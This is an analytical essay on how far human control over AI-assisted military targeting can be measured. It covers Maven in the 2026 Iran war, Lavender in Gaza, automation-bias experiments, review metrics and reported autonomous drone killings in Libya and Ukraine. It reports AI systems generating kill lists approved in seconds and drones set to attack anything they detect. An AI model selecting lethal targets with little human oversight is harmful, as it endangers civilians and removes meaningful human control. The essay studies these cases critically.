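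Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. His statement covers the 80 approvals, and it could be true no matter how much of the selection before them machines did.

Probasco's interviews also contain evidence of human control that counting steps would miss. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and got the developers to improve it. Operators have switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. A user who can recognise when a tool is failing and work without it has more control than one who can only click on its suggestions.

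### How fast the process runs

The best-known figure about Maven comes from the first day of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. Israel National News quotes Admiral Cooper as calling the same 24 hours "nearly double the scale", apparently of the bombing that opened the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

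These comparisons have different baselines. If 1,000 targets is ten times the old limit, the limit was about 100 a day. If 1,000 is nearly double the 2003 figure, US forces hit more than 500 targets in a day 14 years before Project Maven began. Both could be true if 100 was the number of new targets that analysts could find and process in a day, because bombers in 2003 could also hit targets from lists that planners had prepared over months. "Scale" might also refer to aircraft or bombs, not targets. Task & Purpose counts more than 1,500 air strikes in the opening air campaign of 2003, but several strikes may hit one target, so we can't work out the number of targets from that count.

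The first day of strikes in Iran probably included many prepared targets too, since the US command had reviewed targets before the war. A high number of strikes in one day therefore doesn't mean that people or machines selected that many targets that day.

The pace of strikes also changed while the technology stayed much the same. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. The first day accounted for 1,000 of these, and the average after that was about 324 a day, roughly a third of the opening rate. Commanders had probably hit most of the prepared targets, and daily strikes also depend on aircraft, weapons and weather, so the drop does not show that commanders delegated fewer decisions to Maven.

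GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If every processed target was ready to strike, forces that struck about 1,000 targets on their busiest reported day used a fifth of the 5,000 capacity. The rest may have gone to targets that commanders rejected or postponed, or it may have gone unused.

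Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that a "digital target pass", the transfer of a target from the software to a missile unit, took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, and less than a minute by 2024. This is one narrow part of the process, and if most of the original 12 hours was spent waiting and dealing with incompatible networks, the faster transfer involved no change in who chose the target.

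According to Probasco, the army's leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Why a hundredfold staff cut is not a hundredfold handover

The figure of 20 people comes from the same exercises. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps showed that its targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the American cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

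Later versions state the comparison more definitely. In its 2026 report, CSET describes the 2003 operation as requiring "a team of 2,000". In an interview quoted in Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Palantir architect Chad Wahlquist spoke of 2,000 "intelligence officers" reduced to 20. Probasco's wording is looser, because a cell can benefit from people who are neither members of it nor intelligence officers. The study also doesn't specify which measure of performance it used to compare the two cells. The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the other worked in an exercise with practice targets, where company engineers sat beside the soldiers and helped them with the software.

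Even if the figures were exactly comparable, they would not show that machines had taken over 99% of the decisions. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend "like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing" data and the other 97% getting it together.

Applying that share to the 2003 staff gives only a rough idea of what the cut could mean, because Cukor was speaking about analysts in general and many of the 2,000 may have done other work.

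- Analysis: 2,000 × 0.03 = 60 full-time posts
- Gathering data: 2,000 × 0.97 = 1,940 full-time posts

If software gathered all the data and the remaining 20 people only analysed it, the time spent on analysis would fall threefold, from the equivalent of 60 posts to 20, while total staff fell a hundredfold. Of the 1,980 posts saved, 1,940 (98%) would come from gathering data and 40 (2%) from analysis. Machines may not have taken over the judgements made in even those 40 posts, because a clear map might let people analyse faster, or the exercise might have required less analysis than the war did.

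The result is sensitive to Cukor's estimate, which sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement.

| Share of time spent on analysis in 2003 | Equivalent full-time posts | Reduction if 20 people now do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | None |
| 3% | 60 | Threefold |
| 10% | 200 | Tenfold |

Gathering data involves judgement. An analyst who searches for images also chooses where to look and what to ignore, and may notice something odd. When software assembles the picture, it makes some of those small choices instead. The calculation therefore shows only that the staff cut is consistent with anything from almost no delegation to a great deal. An army could achieve much of the cut without any AI, by making its databases compatible.

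### What the Minab school strike reveals about civilian harm

On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Klare reports more than 170 deaths, most of them students, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children. Because the US military was using AI on a large scale for targeting, many people suspected that a machine had chosen the school.

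The investigation points to an outdated entry in the official target database. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the building had once belonged to an Iranian naval facility, and US intelligence still classified it that way. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

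Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, a separate check of the underlying intelligence. US doctrine makes this check optional, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it in this case. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

AI's contribution is uncertain. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also reports that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. RUSI blames faulty historical data and human carelessness, though it thinks AI tools were almost certainly used to track or model the target or to choose the weapon. US officials have said they cannot tell which strikes used AI.

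On any of these accounts, the false description of the building came from people and predated the war. Staff using paper maps could have sent the missile to the same coordinates. If the software did put the school on a list, it passed on a human mistake, and the reviewers failed to catch it. Fast, machine-made lists may have made that failure more likely, but no one can tell from the number of deaths whether they did.

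More automation might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and flag contradictions for a person to review. An army that added this check would give machines a larger role in targeting and might kill fewer civilians.

A ship's Phalanx gun may select and destroy an incoming missile in the open sea with no civilians nearby, which increases delegation without increasing civilian deaths. Civilian deaths may rise because of larger bombs, fighting in cities or looser rules about acceptable harm, even if people choose every target. To use a strike like Minab as evidence of delegation, investigators would have to establish at which step the error occurred and whether a person or a machine made the choice there.

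## How much a human approval contributes

When software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the file records a human decision. The record is the same whether the officer studied the evidence and was ready to refuse or would have approved whatever appeared on the screen. The difference is in what the officer would have done with a bad proposal, which is hard to observe if most proposals are good.

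### What officers reported about Lavender

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly proposed suspected militants in Gaza as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the original report, draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI-generated targets. They described software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members, such as their patterns of communication, and searched for others who shared them.

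The officers said that in earlier wars the army treated only senior militants as targets to be killed at home, and staff cross-checked the evidence on each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the armed wings such a target, which meant tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

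At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about "20 seconds" on each target and handled dozens a day. The check was to confirm that the person was a man, for instance by listening to a voice. Since the armed wings have no women, a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", though after the approval a bombing still required an estimate of civilian deaths.

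Listening for a man's voice could catch cases where Lavender had marked a woman as a target. But B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check would have missed those.

If 10% of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, that is roughly 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, chance alone could move the error rate about three percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample also couldn't cover later changes. When targets ran short, officers lowered the rating at which a person became a target, and the list then included police and civil defence workers. One source said the standard of correctness was itself vague, and asked whether somebody who helped Hamas without a salary should count as a member. Human Rights Watch (2024) found more generally that four digital tools the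 Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

People still made large decisions in this process, but those decisions applied to whole groups. They set the threshold, and one officer, acting alone, added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked when targets came home. If the officers' account is right, the only check on whether a particular man belonged on the list was a 20-second check that the target was male.

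### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. The military denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

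Part of this is compatible with what the officers said, because a directive can require an independent examination that busy targeting staff skip. The denial that Lavender makes predictions is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and then setting a threshold. The officer stressed that humans make the decisions. Three people familiar with the systems also told the Washington Post about Lavender's scores, in an investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted.

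The Post's sources gave a more varied picture of the checking, with analysts taking from three minutes to five hours to vet a proposed target. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another source said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

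*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation and concludes that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. The investigation only partly supports that conclusion, since it describes both the five-hour reviews and the check only that a target was male. Practice probably varied between units and weeks. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the claims of +972's unnamed sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that outsiders cannot fully judge those claims unless the military opens its systems.

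### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject advice that deserves trust. Researchers can measure both in an experiment, because they know the right answer and control when the machine gives a wrong one.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.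 The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was wrong half the time, it contradicted their first answer in about half the rounds, however skilled they were. Assuming hardly anyone switched when the adviser agreed with them, people changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

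When the adviser was an AI, people with a moderate knowledge of AI had the highest estimated chance of switching, at 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge corrects this.

Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, though, because changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most had little reason to prefer their own opinion.

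Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 original respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

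The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, but the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training probably helped, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test about three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that people refuse good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The trial counts cast doubt on this conclusion. The paper says its sample includes only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, and gives 516 such trials for the cadets. But the 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 trials with advice, and the AI should have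 contradicted the first answer in only about half of those. The 44.4% therefore seems to include many trials in which cadets were already right and had nothing to change.

People did much worse when they had no way to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 135 people take part in a simulated drone operation. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A humanoid robot, which had warned them that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy was 72.1% before the robot spoke and fell to 53.8% in the cases where it disagreed.

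The last two experiments are only loosely comparable because the people and tasks differed, but the cadets, who had a guide in front of them, mostly resisted wrong advice, while the drone participants, who had only a fading memory to rely on, mostly followed it. An officer who can hear a suspect's voice but has no other evidence of whether he belongs to Hamas is closer to the position of the drone participants.

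Real reviewers may be more exposed to the machine's influence than either group. People in these experiments committed to an answer before they heard the machine's, whereas a Lavender reviewer began with a name the software had already marked. A virtual-reality task in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) is closer to the reviewer's situation. Participants fly a drone whose aiming mark turns red or blue to show how an AI classifies the object ahead, and the experiment tests how the timing of this advice affects their trust.

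Advice can also change judgements that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. After the first recommendation, 49% of the cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 48% of those with a human. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds just because they were asked again. But the similar results suggest that officers may also rubber-stamp a human analyst's proposals, and that replacing the analyst with software needn't make their approval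 less meaningful.

### Patriot and the limits of supervision

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, even though people were supervising the automation. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to a failure of the automated functions that track aircraft and tell friendly ones from enemy aircraft and missiles. That failure started a chain of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

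The crews were formally in charge, but their presence did not prevent the shootdowns, so requiring someone to supervise the weapon can't by itself guarantee a useful check. However, we can't tell from two accidents how often crews failed, because accidents don't include the times operators correctly overruled the machine.

People can also make a mistake by overruling a machine that is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines army and navy air defence incidents, alongside accidents with cars and airliners. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Training crews to distrust their equipment might have saved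 the aircraft lost in 2003, but it would not have saved Flight 655. A measure of human review therefore has to count the correct machine judgements that people reject as well as the wrong ones they approve.

### Why approval rates cannot separate good review from chance

The approval rate, the share of proposals that reviewers accept, can be nearly the same for careful and careless reviewers. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and mistakenly rejects 2% of the good targets. A careless one ignores the evidence and rejects a random 10% of all proposals, so both approve about 90%.

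| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Good proposals rejected, out of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Proposals approved, out of 1,000 | 902 | 900 |
| Wrong proposals among those approved | 20 (2.2%) | 90 (10%) |

Both reviewers approve about 90% of targets, but the random reviewer approves more than four times as many wrong ones. If each approval led to a strike, the random reviewer would cause 70 more mistaken strikes, with no visible difference in the approval statistics.

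The reason is plain from the formula. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *C* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and *R* the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. Then

approval rate = 1 − *e* × *C* − (1 − *e*) × *R*

Even an analyst who knows the approval rate and the error rate cannot calculate the share of errors a reviewer catches (*C*) or the share of good targets the reviewer rejects (*R*), because there is one equation with two unknowns. At a 10% error rate, a 90% approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer (*C* = 100%, *R* = 0), a random one (both 10%), or one who catches no errors and rejects about 11% of the good targets.

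Very high approval rates are more informative. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of proposals they rejected, so *C* can be no larger than the rejection rate divided by *e*. If 10% of proposals are wrong and officers approve 99%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. For a given approval rate, the limit is tighter when the software makes more errors. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Project Maven's algorithms can drop below 30% in desert terrain. If 70% of proposals were wrong there, a reviewer who approved 90% could have caught at most a seventh of the errors, while the careful reviewer from the example would have approved only 43%. An approval rate can therefore show that reviewers caught few errors, but it can't show that they reviewed well.

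### Errors caught minus good targets rejected

A better measure subtracts one rate from the other:

review score = *C* − *R*

The careful reviewer scores 80% − 2%, or 78 percentage points. The random reviewer scores 10% − 10%, or zero. A reviewer who approves everything or rejects everything also scores zero. Statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to assess medical tests. A positive score means that the reviewer's answer depends on whether the proposal is right, so the reviewer is making a decision rather than rubber-stamping.

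The drone experiment's published figures allow a rough score. If participants' first answers were 72.1% accurate in the disagreements too, participants resisted the robot in about 47% of the cases where it was wrong and 28% of those where it was right, which gives a score of about 19 points. They used their own judgement, but far less than their initial accuracy would have justified.

In a real war nobody can calculate the score directly, because it requires knowing which proposals were wrong. In an exercise, the organisers can plant errors by preparing files on imaginary targets, making some of them wrong in known ways, and mixing them all into the list that reviewers receive from the software. The share of planted errors that reviewers reject estimates *C*, and the share of correct files they reject estimates *R*. Horowitz and Kahn used a similar method when they gave random wrong advice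 to members of the public looking at pictures of aircraft.

Suppose an exercise contains 500 files, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers reject 40 of the wrong files and 9 of the 450 sound ones. The estimated rejection rates are 80% and 2%, and the score is again 78 points. With only 50 errors, the first estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, about 67% to 89%. Quadrupling the number of errors would narrow it to about 74% to 85%. At the 72 seconds per decision that the US Army's goal for Maven allows, one person would need ten hours to review 500 files, so an army could test a targeting cell in a morning by dividing the files among its members.

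The share of planted errors in an exercise can affect how well reviewers score. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If half the files were wrong, as half the advice was in the nine-country study, reviewers would learn to be suspicious and probably score better than they do at work. The errors also need to resemble real ones, such as a phone that has changed hands or a former barracks that is now a school. A woman's name on a list of male fighters would test very little because reviewers would spot it easily.

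Pressure is harder to reproduce in an exercise. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and an officer who is careful in an exercise may not be careful under that pressure. Organisers could add planted files to the real list during a war, but if the safeguards failed, the military might bomb an invented target. Exercises therefore show how well reviewers can perform under given conditions, which is probably better than they perform in combat.

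A single score also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone choosing which houses to bomb should usually care more about catching errors, whereas a crew defending a ship against missiles may die because of one wrong refusal, so it makes sense to publish *C* and *R* alongside the score. Neither covers targets the software failed to propose, because reviewers never see them.

Armed forces would also have to record which proposals came from software, and they don't always do so. The Washington Post's sources said that senior Israeli commanders received intelligence reports without being told whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not adjust their scrutiny. American records have a similar gap. A US air strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official had said that computer vision helped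 find the targets attacked that night. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI played any part in the targeting, and later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described.

### What review time can show

Review time is easier to record than judgement, and B.'s 20 seconds did more than any other detail to make Lavender notorious. But the length of the final review depends on how the work is divided. A commander may approve a bridge as a target in 20 seconds after analysts have spent two weeks confirming who uses it and a lawyer has examined the file. If software had assembled the file a minute earlier and nobody else had read it, those 20 seconds would be the only human review.

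Long reviews can be equally misleading. Participants in the drone experiment could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but the robot still misled them because the image no longer held the information they needed. Staff reviewed the school in Minab several times without correcting its outdated entry. An analyst can spend five hours reading reports about the wrong man without discovering the error if all the reports derive from one mistaken phone record.

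The machine can also influence where reviewers spend their time. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of possible matches that a computer has ranked by similarity. Researchers shuffled the list without telling them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print the false ranking listed as the best match. Anyone timing them would have recorded careful attention, even though a meaningless ranking had steered it.

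Review time is more useful for showing that checks were not made. Twenty seconds is too short to read a suspect's intercepted messages, compare two human sources and check who now uses his phone. If the log shows that one officer spent 20 seconds on the file and that no one else had opened it, nobody did all three checks.

Staffing also limits how long each review can take. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the Israeli targeting centre early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day on nothing but Lavender's 37,000 names, they could spend three minutes on every name in less than a day, but spending five hours on each would take 77 days. An outsider who knew the number of reviewers and targets could therefore calculate the longest possible average review. That average could still include a few long investigations and thousands of glances, and it would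 not show whether the reviewers had any evidence that the software had not supplied.

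## What conflict records and wreckage reveal

Outsiders can seldom watch an officer approve a target, so they rely on the news reports, official statements, videos and debris that become public after an attack. Researchers code the reports into event datasets, in which each row records one attack or clash. Investigators who recover a drone can sometimes see how its makers built and programmed it.

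### What the event datasets record

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a research organisation, records political violence and protests around the world. Each row of its dataset gives the date, place, type of event, two main actors, sources and reported deaths. The first actor listed isn't necessarily the attacker.

ACLED (2026) defines an "Air/drone strike" as any air-to-ground attack by aircraft or drones without other fighting. It uses the same code whether a pilot bombs a bridge, a soldier steers an FPV drone into a truck or a drone picks its own truck to hit. If a strike happens alongside other tactics, such as an exchange of gunfire, ACLED codes the whole event under whichever type ranks highest in its hierarchy, so the category leaves out some drone strikes.

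The software repository R-universe lists another ACLED category, "Remote explosive/landmine/IED", among the permitted values. This category comes closer to measuring delegation, but it mixes landmines with roadside bombs, which a person may have detonated when a particular vehicle passed.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts an event only if an organised group used armed force and caused at least one direct death, according to the codebook for its monthly Candidate dataset. A Harpy strike that destroyed a radar without killing anyone would not appear in the data. The annual dataset has the same variables. *UCDP GED Codebook version 26.1* (Högbladh, 2026) describes its current edition, which uses data that UCDP extracted in March 2026.

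UCDP also records where its information came from. In a sample record about violence in Yemen in 2010, the coders cite two news agencies and separately name the Ministry of Interior as the original source. This helps readers notice when several articles repeat a single claim.

A separate UCDP dataset on drone attacks has an "operator" field, which UCDP defines as the actor operating the drone, meaning a party to the conflict. The entry would be the same whether a Russian pilot or Russian software chose the target.

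Two British organisations focus on victims. Airwars investigates reports of civilian harm, and Action on Armed Violence (AOAV) counts the people whom explosive weapons kill and injure, mostly from news reports. Neither has a standard field for how the attacker selected the target, which journalists rarely know. Official records may not provide this information either. In *Autonomous military targeting*, an AOAV article, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomy.

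The OECD's monitor of AI incidents is the only one of these datasets that starts from the technology. Software gathers news articles about an event and writes a summary. Each entry lists the type of harm, the industry, the people affected and the task the AI performed, such as object detection. The label "object detection" could apply both to a drone that detects objects for its pilot and to one that attacks what it detects.

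The monitor tracks news, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to count attacks. OECD's *Turkey's STM KARGU AI Drone Secures First Armor-Piercing Export Deal* (2025) is about a sales contract. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) is about a test that reportedly took place in 2024, but a graph of entries by month would show it as a rise in 2026.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone heading for a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials believe its software was meant to choose the exact target at the station. The table shows what each dataset's fields would record about the attack.

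| Dataset | What the fields would capture | Nearest thing to target selection |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Date, place, Russia as an actor, an air or drone strike, three deaths | Type of event, which doesn't separate drones from crewed aircraft |
| UCDP Candidate | Date, place, parties, sources, low, best and high estimates of deaths | None |
| UCDP drone dataset | Much the same | Operator, meaning Russia |
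| Airwars and AOAV | Civilian casualties, type of weapon, suspected attacker | None |
| OECD monitor | Type of harm, people affected, task of the AI | Task of the AI |

The OECD did publish an entry on this attack, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026). According to its summary, the drone independently selected and struck the gas station. The newspaper investigation that revealed how the drone worked found that people had selected the gas station and that the drone hit a wall before reaching it. A coder who relied on the summary would therefore wrongly attribute the choice of target to the machine.

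### The strike that US Central Command could not classify

Armed forces hold better records than news agencies, but those records may also omit how a target was found. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq in February 2024, was standing a few metres from a parked car when an American strike hit it. US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find threats. Airwars describes this as the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes.

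The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence that didn't mention the circumstances. Central Command denied there was any indication that AI was used in the targeting, and also said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

Both answers could be true, though they look contradictory, if the "comprehensive internal investigation" that the command cited never examined the question. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. The assessments are mainly meant to establish whether civilians were harmed. Such an assessment would contain no sign of AI even if analysts had used it.

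Airwars has not shown that AI picked out the car. Its case relies on the date of the strike and Moore's general remark, but computer vision might have found some of that night's targets and contributed nothing to others. Even if software detected the car, that would not show who chose it as a target, since an analyst might then have spent days studying it.

The information does exist earlier in the process. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's image analysis, said the agency had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff kept that notice in the target file and copied it into the strike record, Central Command could at least answer the question for later strikes.

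### Libya: two paragraphs about the Kargu-2

Most accounts of the first autonomous killing begin with the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. The claim comes from two paragraphs of a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. In 2020 the Tripoli government's forces drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, attacked convoys and retreating soldiers. It said operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity".

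The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy. "Without requiring" describes what the drones could do, so an operator may still have had a working link and used it. The panel gave no date, place or number for any Kargu-2 attack. Many news reports give the date as March 2020, but that is when the Tripoli government announced its offensive. In its table of embargo violations, the panel dates its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May.

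The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Some journalists inferred deaths from its remark about "significant casualties". An article from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applied the remark to Haftar's troops. In the panel's text, the remark directly follows a mention of Pantsir air defence systems and seems to refer to them. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed people.

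The panel's sources are hard to assess. Its footnotes support the announcement of the offensive and the use of electronic jamming, but not the sentence about how operators programmed the drones. For the Kargu-2, the panel refers readers to a one-page infographic. Theatrum Belli, a French military affairs site, notes that the panel worked mostly remotely because of the war and the pandemic, and that it relied on testimony and social media. Without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic, it would have been hard for anyone to establish that they flew with no operator.

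Experts who read the same paragraphs disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher, told The Verge that the text "heavily implies" an autonomous attack by a drone using machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said we don't know whether it did. He added that long-range missiles and howitzers were also in use, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

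*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sets out two possibilities for how the drones worked. If they could distinguish many kinds of target and carry out every step of a strike, they would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If they only locked on to objects and followed them, they would resemble older weapons such as heat-seeking missiles, though people on the ground could not have told the difference.

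STM, the manufacturer, advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could respond to vehicles and people. But after the panel's report appeared, STM's chief executive said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to the EurAsian Times. The evidence supports the claim that Kargu-2s reached Libya, in breach of the embargo, and perhaps that they could attack without a data link to an operator, but it doesn't establish that one of them chose and killed a person.

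### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker and supplier, told reporters at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around 2024, in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying the drones had no connection to anyone, not even for video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

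If the account is accurate, people chose an area and a time and left almost everything else to the machines, which would be a much broader delegation than a search for one type of vehicle. The account also gives the number of drones, their mode and the rough location, none of which the UN panel gave for Libya.

The deaths, though, are inferred from images from the later drones. Artillery, mines and piloted drones were also killing people in Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town. Attributing two bodies and a truck to the ten quadcopters would require images of the same spot from shortly before the attack, or fragments of the drones beside the bodies.

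Kokhanovskyy is also the only source for the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't. As a supplier, he gains from a reputation for advanced weapons, but he volunteered a story that embarrasses his own government, which makes outright invention less likely.

Later accounts are firmer than the original, though none adds a second witness. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) changed "a couple of soldiers" to two soldiers killed. In *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, Wilkins called the incident the "first confirmed death" from a fully autonomous robot weapon. The OECD's entry also calls it confirmed.

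### Ukraine's ban and its tests

Kokhanovskyy's story is awkward for Kyiv because Ukraine officially says it doesn't field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Ukraine has also supported UN resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force.

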